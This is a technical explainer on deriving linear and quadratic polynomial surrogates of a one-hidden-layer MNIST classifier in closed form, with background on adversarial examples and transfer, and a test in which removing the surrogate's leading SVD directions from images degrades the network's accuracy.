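# Adversarial Examples from Polynomial Surrogates of Neural Networks, and How Well They Transfer

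## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and polynomials

A neural network image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The full formula is far too long for a person to read. A polynomial of degree one or two is much simpler, because its coefficients give the effect of each pixel, or each pair of pixels, on each score. If such a polynomial stands in for the network, does the network share its weaknesses?

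Belrose and Rigg (2025) tested this directly in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*. They used the weights of a small handwritten-digit classifier to derive linear and quadratic surrogates for it, worked out which changes to the images would make the surrogates less accurate, and then tried those changes on the original network.

### Adversarial examples and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would still label it correctly. Write $x$ for the clean input, $y$ for its correct label and $r$ for the alteration, or perturbation. The adversarial example is then $x^* = x + r$, and the attack succeeds when the model assigns $x^*$ to a class other than $y$. With no limit on $r$ the task would be trivial, since anyone can repaint a 3 as a 7. The attacker therefore works within a perturbation budget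 $\varepsilon$, the largest size that $r$ may have under a stated norm. Most experiments on images use one of two norms:

$$\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits how much each pixel can change, and every pixel can change by the full amount. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the overall length of $r$, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1. On these 784 pixels, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25 allows an $\ell_2$ length of up to 7, while an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, spread evenly, changes each pixel by about 0.18.

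How large a change is harmless depends on the images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than 1/255 of an 8-bit image's range, because the format discards such differences. They allow changes of up to 0.007 in their demonstration on an image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On MNIST they allow 0.25, because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still easily read the altered digits.

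An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a class the attacker chose beforehand. Both usually use a new perturbation for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is one fixed $r$ that causes errors on many inputs. Belrose and Rigg's attack on the linear replacement also applies the same operation to every image, but it removes chosen directions from the image instead of adding a bounded change. No norm bound limits what such a projection attack removes, so the only way to tell whether a person would still label the images correctly is to look at them.

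### Two gradient attacks

During training, a loss $L(x, y)$ measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full $\varepsilon$. Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient is $(3, -0.2)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1)$, although the loss is fifteen times less sensitive to the second pixel than to the first. This is sensible under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, since changing the second pixel doesn't limit how much the first can change. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the step should follow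 the gradient itself, $r = \varepsilon\,\nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$, which here gives about $(0.100, -0.007)$. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) call this version the fast gradient method in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. FGSM is exactly the best attack on a linear model, but on a network it relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which may fail before the step is complete.

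Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the nearest point within the budget around the clean image. For $\ell_\infty$, the projection clips each pixel. If a pixel starts at 0.5, the budget is 0.1 and a step moves the pixel to 0.63, the projection sets it back to 0.6. For $\ell_2$, the projection shortens $r$ to length $\varepsilon$ whenever $r$ is longer than that.

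PGD can end at different points depending on where it starts. To test how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took a handful of images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each image. The end points were far apart but had very similar losses. They therefore conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist, so PGD is a strong baseline for judging other attacks but is not proven to find the highest loss.

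### Local and global surrogates

A surrogate is a simpler or more accessible model that an attacker uses in place of the target network to compute the attack. A polynomial can serve as a surrogate in two ways.

A local surrogate matches the network near one input. The usual choice is a Taylor expansion. For a single output $s$, which may be one class score or the loss,

$$s(x + r) \approx s(x) + g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r,$$

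where $g$ is the gradient of $s$ at $x$ and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. FGSM uses the first two terms, with the loss as $s$. Each new image needs its own expansion.

A global surrogate is one polynomial fitted to the network over a whole distribution of inputs. For a single score, a linear surrogate has the form $w^\top x + c$ and a quadratic surrogate has the form $x^\top A x + w^\top x + c$. The linear and quadratic approximants are the polynomials of these forms with the least mean squared error over that distribution. A linear approximant has the same slope at every image, so the direction that raises a given score fastest is the same for every image.

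ReLU, the function $\max(0, x)$ used as the nonlinear step in many networks, shows how far the two kinds can differ. Its local linear surrogate is $x$ at $x = 1$ and the constant 0 at $x = -1$. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the linear approximant is $0.40 + 0.5x$, whose slope is halfway between ReLU's slopes of 0 and 1 and so matches neither. The quadratic approximant is $0.20 + 0.5x + 0.20x^2$.

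The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much of the network's output a surrogate $\hat f$ misses:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \hat f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x)\|^2}, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant equal to the average output. In the ReLU example, the linear approximant reaches an $R^2$ of 0.73 and the quadratic one 0.97. For their trained digit classifier, Belrose and Rigg report quadratic approximants that explain over 95% of the variance (an FVU below 0.05).

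A high $R^2$ does not guarantee a good attack. $R^2$ measures how well output values match on average over likely inputs, but an attack depends on slopes and moves the input to values that are rare under the distribution. For example, the quadratic approximant of ReLU has a negative slope when $x$ is below about $-1.25$, which covers a tenth of the inputs, while ReLU is flat there. At $x = -5$, the approximant is 2.7 and ReLU is 0. A close fit makes it plausible that the surrogate and the original network share weaknesses, but only a test on the original network can establish this.

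### Reading directions off the coefficients

The linear approximant of a classifier has one coefficient for each pair of pixel and class. Collect them in a matrix $\beta$ with a row per pixel and a column per class, so that the scores are $\beta^\top x$ plus a constant. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any such matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$\beta = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

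The $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of images, the $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of scores, and the singular values $\sigma_i \ge 0$ are in descending order. Moving the input one unit along $u_i$ moves the scores $\sigma_i$ units along $v_i$.

Take a matrix that MIT OpenCourseWare sets as an exercise, and treat it as a classifier with two pixels and two classes:

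$$\beta = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ -1 & 7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{aligned} \sigma_1 &\approx 8.94, & u_1 &= \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1), & v_1 &= \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{10}}(1, 3), \\ \sigma_2 &\approx 4.47, & u_2 &= \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(-1, 1), & v_2 &= \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{10}}(-3, 1). \end{aligned}$$

Raising both pixels together moves the scores twice as far as lowering the first and raising the second. But the predicted class depends only on the difference between the two scores, and a unit step in either direction changes that difference by the same amount, 5.66. A direction with a larger singular value therefore moves the scores further but doesn't necessarily have more effect on the predicted class.

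A quadratic approximant has, for each class, a symmetric matrix $A$ of coefficients for pairs of pixels. Eigendecomposition splits it as $A = QDQ^\top$, where the columns $q_i$ of $Q$ are perpendicular eigenvectors of length one and $D$ holds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ on its diagonal. The spectral theorem, the central result in TU Delft's *Symmetric Matrices*, guarantees that every symmetric matrix has such a decomposition. The quadratic part of the score then becomes a weighted sum of squares, $x^\top A x = \sum_i \lambda_i (q_i^\top x)^2$. For example,

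$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 3,\; q_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1), \qquad \lambda_2 = -1,\; q_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, -1).$$

An image's component along $q_1$ raises the score and its component along $q_2$ lowers it, regardless of sign. An attacker who adds a multiple of $q_1$ therefore has to know the image's current value of $q_1^\top x$. A unit step along $q_1$ raises the score by 9 if $q_1^\top x = 1$, but lowers it by 3 if $q_1^\top x = -1$.

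### Transfer, and who holds the weights

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit inputs and see the predictions. A gray-box attacker falls in between, and may know the architecture but not the parameters, for instance.

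An attacker who lacks a network's weights can train a surrogate, or substitute model, attack it with full access to its gradients, and submit the results to the original network. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) studies a strict version in which the attacker sends no queries to the original network while preparing the attack. An attack transfers when it is computed on one model and also fools another.

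A polynomial computed from the weights instead serves mainly as a test of understanding. It adds little to anyone's ability to do harm, because whoever can compute it already has the network and can run PGD on it directly. Belrose and Rigg reason that if attacks on their approximants also work on the network, this is evidence that the approximants capture the network's behaviour on inputs unlike those in the distribution they were fitted to.

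That inference has a gap because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. An attack can therefore transfer between two models because both learned from similar data, even if neither is a faithful copy of the other. Successful transfer would be stronger evidence if the approximant's attack did better than one from a linear model trained separately on the same task.

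Tramèr and colleagues count an adversarial example only if both models classified the clean input correctly and the altered input fools the surrogate. The transfer rate is the share of these examples that also fool the original network. Suppose both models classify 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, the attack fools the surrogate on 600 of the 900, and 420 of those 600 also fool the original network. The transfer rate is 420/600, or 70%. Without the first condition, images that either model misclassified from the start could be counted as successes of the attack, even though the perturbation did not cause those errors.

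The transfer rate does not measure how often the attack worked on the surrogate, and the two figures can differ widely. In one comparison on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues used convex optimisation to search the region around each image where the surrogate is exactly linear. The method found an adversarial example for 93% of the test images, but its transfer rate to a second network was 17%, compared with 95% for the fast gradient method. Belrose and Rigg instead measure the network's accuracy on the whole test set after the attack. This accuracy is not directly comparable with a transfer rate, because it includes images that the network misclassified before any change and images on which the attack failed against the surrogate.

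## Converting a trained network into a linear or quadratic function

Belrose and Rigg compute their surrogate directly from the weights of a trained network. Their closed-form method requires a network with one hidden layer and inputs from a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. Another method is to run the network on many inputs and fit a polynomial to the outputs by gradient descent. This works for any input distribution, but it can take a lot of computation and doesn't show how the coefficients depend on the weights.

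A network of this kind is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP). Its scores are

$$f(x) = W_2\,\psi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ and the biases $b_1$ turn the pixels into one number per hidden unit, the pre-activation. The nonlinear function $\psi$, which is ReLU in the digit classifier, acts on each pre-activation separately. $W_2$ and $b_2$ then combine the results into class scores.

Among all distributions with a given mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so using it requires the fewest assumptions about the inputs beyond those two statistics. Belrose and Rigg argue that this keeps the surrogate from fitting peculiarities of one training set. However, the surrogate then approximates the network's behavior on Gaussian samples, which may look quite unlike real images.

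### The slope and the intercept

The linear approximant has scores $\beta^\top x + c$. Ordinary least squares gives its coefficients:

$$\beta = \mathrm{Cov}[x]^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x, f(x)], \qquad c = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \beta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[x].$$

The mean and covariance of $x$ are known from the start. That leaves the average output $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$ and the cross-covariance between pixels and scores.

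Each pre-activation $y_i$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables plus a constant, so it is Gaussian too, with some mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $t$, and $\varphi(t)$ for its density at $t$. The average output of a ReLU unit is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i)] = m_i\,\Phi(m_i/s_i) + s_i\,\varphi(m_i/s_i).$$

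Multiplying these averages by $W_2$ and adding $b_2$ gives $\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, has a similar formula. For other nonlinear functions, the averages can be computed with a numerical integral over one variable.

The cross-covariance follows from Stein's lemma, which applies because $x$ and $y$ are jointly Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\psi(y_i), x_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, x_j)\;\mathbb{E}[\psi'(y_i)].$$

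In one dimension, the lemma follows from integration by parts. The normal density satisfies $\varphi'(t) = -t\,\varphi(t)$, so for a standard normal $t$ the average of $t\,\psi(t)$ equals the average of $\psi'(t)$. Belrose and Rigg state the lemma with $\mathbb{E}[\psi(y_i)x_j]$ on the left, which equals the covariance only if $x_j$ has mean zero. Raw pixel values don't have mean zero, so an implementation needs the covariance.

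ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and slope 0 otherwise. The average slope $\mathbb{E}[\psi'(y_i)]$ is therefore the probability $p_i = \Phi(m_i/s_i)$ that unit $i$ is active. The covariance between pre-activations and pixels is $W_1\Sigma$, and the factor $\Sigma$ cancels against $\mathrm{Cov}[x]^{-1}$:

$$\beta^\top = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(p)\,W_1.$$

The linear approximant is the original network with each ReLU replaced by multiplication by $p_i$, the share of inputs on which that ReLU is active. The network's Jacobian at any single input has the same form as $\beta^\top$, with a 1 or a 0 in place of each $p_i$. So $\beta^\top$ is the average Jacobian, and each column of $\beta$ is the average gradient of one class score.

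### Adding products of pixels

For the quadratic approximant, Belrose and Rigg add every product $x_i x_j$ with $i \le j$ to the list of inputs. Two pixels, for example, become the five features $x_1, x_2, x_1^2, x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. Any quadratic function of the pixels is a linear function of these features plus a constant, so the least-squares formula still applies, with the feature list in place of $x$.

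The covariance matrix of the features now involves averages of up to four pixels multiplied together. For Gaussian variables, an extension of Isserlis's theorem gives these averages. It sums over all the ways to divide the factors into singles and pairs, where each single contributes its mean and each pair its covariance. With three factors this reads

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2X_3] = \mu_1\mu_2\mu_3 + \mu_1 C_{23} + \mu_2 C_{13} + \mu_3 C_{12},$$

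where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of $X_i$ and $X_j$.

The cross-covariance between features and scores requires averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[\psi(X)\,Y_1Y_2]$, where $X$ is a pre-activation and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are pixels. This is an integral over three variables. To reduce it to integrals over $X$ alone, Belrose and Rigg regress each pixel on the pre-activation:

$$Y_i = \alpha_i + \beta_i X + \epsilon_i.$$

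Here $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the intercept and slope of that regression, and $\epsilon_i$ is the residual. The residual is uncorrelated with $X$, and for jointly Gaussian variables this makes it independent of $X$. Multiplying out $Y_1Y_2$ gives nine terms. Those with exactly one residual average to zero, and the rest give

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi(X)Y_1Y_2] = \beta_1\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(X)X^2] + (\alpha_1\beta_2 + \alpha_2\beta_1)\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(X)X] + \big(\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(X)].$$

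Equation 16 in Belrose and Rigg misprints the last coefficient as the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)$; it should be the sum $\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)$. For example, let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the same standard normal variable $Y$, independent of $X$. Then $\alpha_i = \beta_i = 0$ and the residual is $Y$, with variance 1, so $\mathbb{E}[\psi(X)Y_1Y_2] = \mathbb{E}[\psi(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = \mathbb{E}[\psi(X)]$. The sum gives this value, while the printed product gives zero. The paper's general proof leads to the sum, so the error doesn't affect the method. The general theorem also stops the powers of $X$ at $n-1$, but for $n$ pixels they run up to $n$.

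The remaining terms are averages of $\mathrm{ReLU}(X)X^k$ for a standard normal $X$. Each equals $I_{k+1}$, where $I_k$ is the integral of $t^k\varphi(t)$ over positive $t$. These integrals satisfy $I_1 = \varphi(0) \approx 0.399$ and $I_k = (k-1)\,I_{k-2}$ for $k \ge 2$. For instance, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(X)X^2$ is $I_3 = 2I_1 \approx 0.798$.

The same reduction also works for gated linear units (GLUs), which many recent language models use in place of ordinary MLP layers. A GLU multiplies each nonlinear unit by a second weighted sum of the inputs, which adds one more Gaussian factor to each average. Belrose and Rigg released polyapprox, a library for NumPy and PyTorch that computes the approximations for both kinds of layer.

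### Coefficients as average derivatives

The quadratic coefficients are also averages of derivatives. Suppose first that $x$ is standard normal, so its pixels are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $s$ be one class score. The features $x_i$, $x_ix_j$ for $i<j$, and $x_i^2 - 1$ all have mean zero and are uncorrelated. Each coefficient is therefore the covariance of its feature with $s$, divided by the feature's variance.

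Applying Stein's lemma once gives $\mathbb{E}[s\,x_i] = \mathbb{E}[\partial_i s]$. Applying it twice gives $\mathbb{E}[s\,x_ix_j] = \mathbb{E}[\partial_i\partial_j s]$ for two different pixels and $\mathbb{E}[s\,(x_i^2-1)] = \mathbb{E}[\partial_i^2 s]$ for a single one. Since $x_i^2-1$ has variance 2, its coefficient is half the average second derivative. The coefficient of $x_ix_j$ splits evenly between two entries of the symmetric matrix $A$, so each of these is also half an average second derivative. Altogether, $A$ is half the average Hessian. A change of variables extends this to any Gaussian:

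$$\hat s(x) = \mathbb{E}[s] + \bar g^\top (x-\mu) + \tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \bar H\,(x-\mu) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\bar H\Sigma),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient and $\bar H$ the average Hessian.

For ReLU networks the last identity looks wrong. Such a network is made of flat pieces, so its Hessian is zero at almost every input, and the average of zeros is zero. But the slope changes where the pieces meet, and the Hessians at individual points miss this. Take one unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x + b)$ with standard normal inputs. Its gradient jumps from 0 to $w$ wherever $w^\top x + b$ crosses zero. The pre-activation has mean $b$ and standard deviation $|w|$, so its density at zero is $\varphi(b/|w|)/|w|$. Weighting the jump by this density gives

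$$\bar g = w\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{|w|}\right), \qquad A = \tfrac12\bar H = \frac{\varphi(b/|w|)}{2|w|}\;ww^\top.$$

Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, derive equivalent coefficients for units with weight vectors of length one and use these coefficients for the reverse task of recovering a network's weights from its inputs and outputs.

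As an example, let $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = 5$, so that $|w| = 5$ and $b/|w| = 1$. The unit is active on 84% of inputs, and

$$\bar g \approx (2.52,\ 3.37), \qquad A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.22 & 0.29 \\ 0.29 & 0.39 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the bias is $-5$ instead, the unit is active on only 16% of inputs and the average gradient shrinks to about $(0.48, 0.63)$. The quadratic matrix stays the same, because the pre-activation is just as likely to lie near zero.

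In *SmoothHess*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) give "average Hessian" a precise meaning for ReLU networks by replacing the network's output at each point with its average over Gaussian noise around that point. The smoothed function has no kinks, so it has an ordinary Hessian. They prove that a variant of Stein's lemma gives exactly this Hessian, even though the network itself is not smooth. Apart from its constant term, the quadratic approximant for a single Gaussian is therefore the second-order Taylor expansion, around the mean input, of the network smoothed over the whole input distribution.

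The linear approximants for MNIST use a mixture of Gaussians, with one component for each digit. For mixtures, Belrose and Rigg use the law of total covariance. They compute the covariance between pixels and scores within each component, average these, and add the covariance between the components' mean inputs and mean scores.

With a mixture, the slope is no longer simply the average gradient. Suppose half of all inputs to a ReLU lie in a narrow cluster around $-1$ and half in one around 3. The average gradient is 0.5, but the least-squares line has a slope of about 0.75 because the difference between the clusters dominates the fit, and the line runs from an output of 0 at $-1$ to an output of 3 at 3. Similarly, the linear coefficients for MNIST reflect both how the scores differ between typical digits and how they change around each digit.

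### One ReLU unit in numbers

The smallest case is the earlier ReLU example, with a single standard normal input $z$ and no bias. The constant term is the average of ReLU, $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$, and the slope is 0.5, the probability that the unit is active. For the quadratic term, the recursion gave 0.798 as the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)z^2$. Subtracting the average of ReLU leaves 0.399, and dividing by 2, the variance of $z^2-1$, gives 0.199. So

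$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199\,(z^2-1).$$

These are the first terms of the Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) notes that cutting this expansion off at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the least mean squared error.

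Because the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up. ReLU has a mean square of 1/2, and the square of its mean is $1/(2\pi)$, so its variance is 0.341. The linear term contributes $0.5^2 = 0.25$ of this and the quadratic term $2 \times 0.199^2 = 0.080$, which gives the earlier $R^2$ values of 0.73 for the linear fit and 0.97 for the quadratic fit. There is no cubic term, and the fourth-degree term adds about 2% of the variance, based on the coefficients in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024). Beyond that, a bound in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) implies that halving the typical error takes roughly two and a half times the degree.

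The good fit depends heavily on the bias. Applying the same formulas to $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + b)$ gives these shares:

| Bias $b$ | Inputs on which the unit is active | Variance explained by the linear term | Variance explained by both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 97% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% | 80% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 35% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |

A unit that is active on most inputs is nearly linear, but one that is rarely active is zero almost everywhere with an occasional spike, which a quadratic fits badly. Higher degrees don't solve this. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) proves that, for any fixed degree, the share of the unit's output that a polynomial captures falls towards zero as the bias becomes more negative.

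A network's scores combine many units, so they can be closer to linear than any single unit or further from it, depending on how the units' weights relate to one another. Suppose a score is the sum of 100 units without bias, whose pre-activations have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with one another. The covariance between the linear parts of two units is $0.25 \times 0.3$, but between their quadratic parts it is only $0.080 \times 0.3^2$, and the covariances at higher degrees are smaller still. The linear term therefore explains about 90% of the variance of the sum, and the linear and quadratic terms together explain 99.8%. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, which equals $|z|$, the linear parts cancel, so the linear approximant explains none of the variance, while the quadratic one explains 88%.

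### The cost for 784 pixels

The linear approximant takes little compute because it requires only a $784 \times 784$ covariance matrix. For an MNIST image, the quadratic approximant uses 308,504 features, consisting of the 784 pixels and their $784 \times 785/2 = 307{,}720$ products. With ten classes, it has about 3.1 million coefficients.

Even without the individual pixels as features, the covariance matrix has $9.47 \times 10^{10}$ entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 379 gigabytes, more than the memory of the H100 graphics card that Belrose and Rigg use for comparison. Solving the linear system takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features, and so to the sixth power of the number of pixels. Doubling the width and height of the images would multiply the work by about 4,000.

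Belrose and Rigg therefore start from standard normal inputs, for which the covariance matrix of the features is diagonal, with entries of 1 and 2, and each coefficient can be computed with a single division. They then fine-tune these coefficients by stochastic gradient descent on samples from the MNIST mixture. The squared error is a convex function of the coefficients, so it has no poor local minima, and the result should be close to the least-squares solution. It is not exact, however, and Belrose and Rigg attribute the visible noise in their quadratic results to the fine-tuning. For MNIST, only the linear approximants are computed in closed form.

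The average-derivative formula suggests starting from a single Gaussian with the overall mean and covariance of MNIST, which should resemble the digits more closely than the standard normal and be just as practical. For a single Gaussian with any mean and covariance, the quadratic matrix is a weighted sum of $w_iw_i^\top$ over the hidden units, so it can be computed without building the huge covariance matrix. The difficulty comes from using a mixture of Gaussians.

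For a layer with $k$ inputs and $d$ hidden units, an approximant of degree $n$ requires an array of $dk^n$ numbers. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 40,000 hidden units would need $4 \times 10^{12}$ numbers even at degree two. Belrose and Rigg conclude that two is the highest practical degree for large models, and that if the quadratic fit is poor, their method alone can do little to interpret the layer.

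### How well the surrogates fit during training

To measure the fit, Belrose and Rigg trained an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST. They used batches of 64 images, a weight decay of 0.1, and the schedule-free AdamW optimizer with 1,000 warm-up steps. The paper does not state the width of the hidden layer. They saved checkpoints at logarithmically spaced training steps and computed a linear and a quadratic approximant for each.

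They measured the FVU on samples from a Gaussian mixture with the means and covariances of the ten digit classes, not on real images. They chose MNIST partly because people find it hard to tell such samples from real digits. Even so, the FVU only measures how well the polynomials match the network on synthetic digits from the distribution they were fitted to. Real digits may have features that means and covariances don't capture, and the network may respond to those features in ways the polynomials don't match. The projection attack on the linear coefficients gives some evidence about real digits, because it uses the MNIST test set.

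The quadratic approximant still explained over 95% of the variance at the end of training, but the linear one became less accurate. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) began to climb steeply between 500 and 1,000 steps and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic FVU stayed nearly constant. The linear surrogate therefore starts to lose accuracy very early, since 1,000 steps amount to about one pass through the 60,000 training images. Belrose and Rigg call this period the "quadratic phase" of training, in which the network learns to use pairs of pixels as well as single ones.

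The result broadly fits their hypothesis that networks learn simple functions first and more complex ones later. But they had expected the linear fit to start out good and get steadily worse, whereas both fits improved during the first few hundred steps. They suggest that training may first remove noise left over from the random initial weights. The early improvement disappears when they compare the network and the approximants by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their class probabilities instead of by raw scores. The later rise in the linear error is the firmer finding because it appears with both measures.

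When drawn as images, the linear coefficients for the digit 3 and the leading eigenvector of its quadratic matrix both looked most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps of an especially long training run. Later, the network began to overfit and the images became harder to interpret.

### Deeper networks and transformers

The closed-form derivation covers only one hidden layer because its formulas require Gaussian inputs, and the outputs of a ReLU layer are not Gaussian. The average-derivative identities only require the input to the whole network to be Gaussian, so averaging a deep network's gradients over random inputs still estimates its linear coefficients. Torop and colleagues' method also estimates the average Hessian using only gradients. They applied it to networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but with noise around one input at a time, so the result is a smoothed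 local surrogate rather than a global one.

Wu and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center, estimate a network's average output without sampling. They calculate the mean, the covariance and higher-order statistics that measure departures from a Gaussian for each layer's activations, using those of the previous layer. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and random weights, their estimates had lower mean squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They did not estimate a surrogate's coefficients, but the method could in principle provide the linear ones, because the average gradient is the derivative of the average output with respect to the mean input. Whether it would be accurate enough for trained networks is an open question.

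The R package nn2poly also converts densely connected networks into polynomials, using a Taylor expansion of each nonlinear function. Each expansion is local, unlike a least-squares fit. The manual, *Package {nn2poly}* (Morala and Ucar, 2026), describes a function that adds the norm constraints the algorithm requires, so the method is not designed for networks trained without them.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) runs a transformer on real data, records the inputs and outputs of each MLP layer, and fits a linear function to them by regularised least squares. It then replaces the layer with that function and measures how well the model predicts held-out text. This method needs no Gaussian assumption, but the surrogate depends on the chosen text as well as on the weights. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids conversion by building transformers from exactly polynomial layers.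 Composing many such layers raises the degree, and the whole network can have too many coefficients to write out.

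## Removing the linear surrogate's main directions from MNIST images

If the linear approximant captures what the digit classifier responds to, then removing from an image everything the approximant responds to should make the classifier fail too. Belrose and Rigg tested this on the MNIST test set by measuring the accuracy of the classifier and both approximants.

### The projection

The coefficient matrix $\beta$ has 784 rows and ten columns, so its SVD has at most ten components, each with a direction $u_i$ in the space of images. To delete the first $k$ directions, Belrose and Rigg multiply every image by

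$$P_k = I - \sum_{i=1}^k u_i u_i^\top, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad P_k x = x - \sum_{i=1}^k (u_i^\top x)\,u_i.$$

The number $u_i^\top x$ measures how much of direction $u_i$ the image contains. The projection subtracts that amount for each of the $k$ directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged.

The earlier two-pixel classifier, with $\beta = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ -1 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$ and $u_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)$, gives the image $x = (0.6, 0.2)$ the scores $\beta^\top x = (2.8, 4.4)$, so it predicts the second class. Deleting $u_1$ subtracts the average of the two pixels, 0.4, from each. The image becomes $(0.2, -0.2)$ and its scores become $(1.2, -0.4)$, so the prediction switches to the first class.

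The second pixel is now negative, but MNIST pixels can't be negative. Belrose and Rigg don't describe clipping pixels back to the valid range. Clipping would restore part of what the projection removed. In the example, clipping would give the image $(0.2, 0)$, whose two scores are tied.

Belrose and Rigg delete the directions in order of singular value, which isn't necessarily the fastest way to lower accuracy. Deleting $u_i$ changes the scores by $-\sigma_i (u_i^\top x)\,v_i$, which depends on the image $x$ as well as on $\sigma_i$. If all images contain nearly the same amount of $u_i$, deleting it removes little of what distinguishes the digits, even when $\sigma_i$ is large. Because only differences between scores affect the prediction, deleting nine well-chosen directions is enough to make the linear approximant predict the same class for every image.

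### What happened to the three models

Deleting four directions reduced the ReLU network's accuracy on the test images to below 50%. Deleting all ten, which make up about 1.3% of the 784 dimensions, reduced it to close to chance. The accuracy of the linear and quadratic approximants fell along with the network's as more directions were deleted.

To show that the digits remain legible, Belrose and Rigg print the same 3 after each of the ten deletions and a random example of every digit after all ten. They judge that the altered images closely resemble the originals. They did not ask people to label a larger sample, so the claim that these are adversarial examples depends on the printed digits.

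Equal accuracy is also weaker evidence than agreement on individual images, because the network and an approximant could each classify half of the images correctly but fail on entirely different images. Counting how often the two models give the same wrong answer for an image would show whether the approximant predicts the network's errors or only their number.

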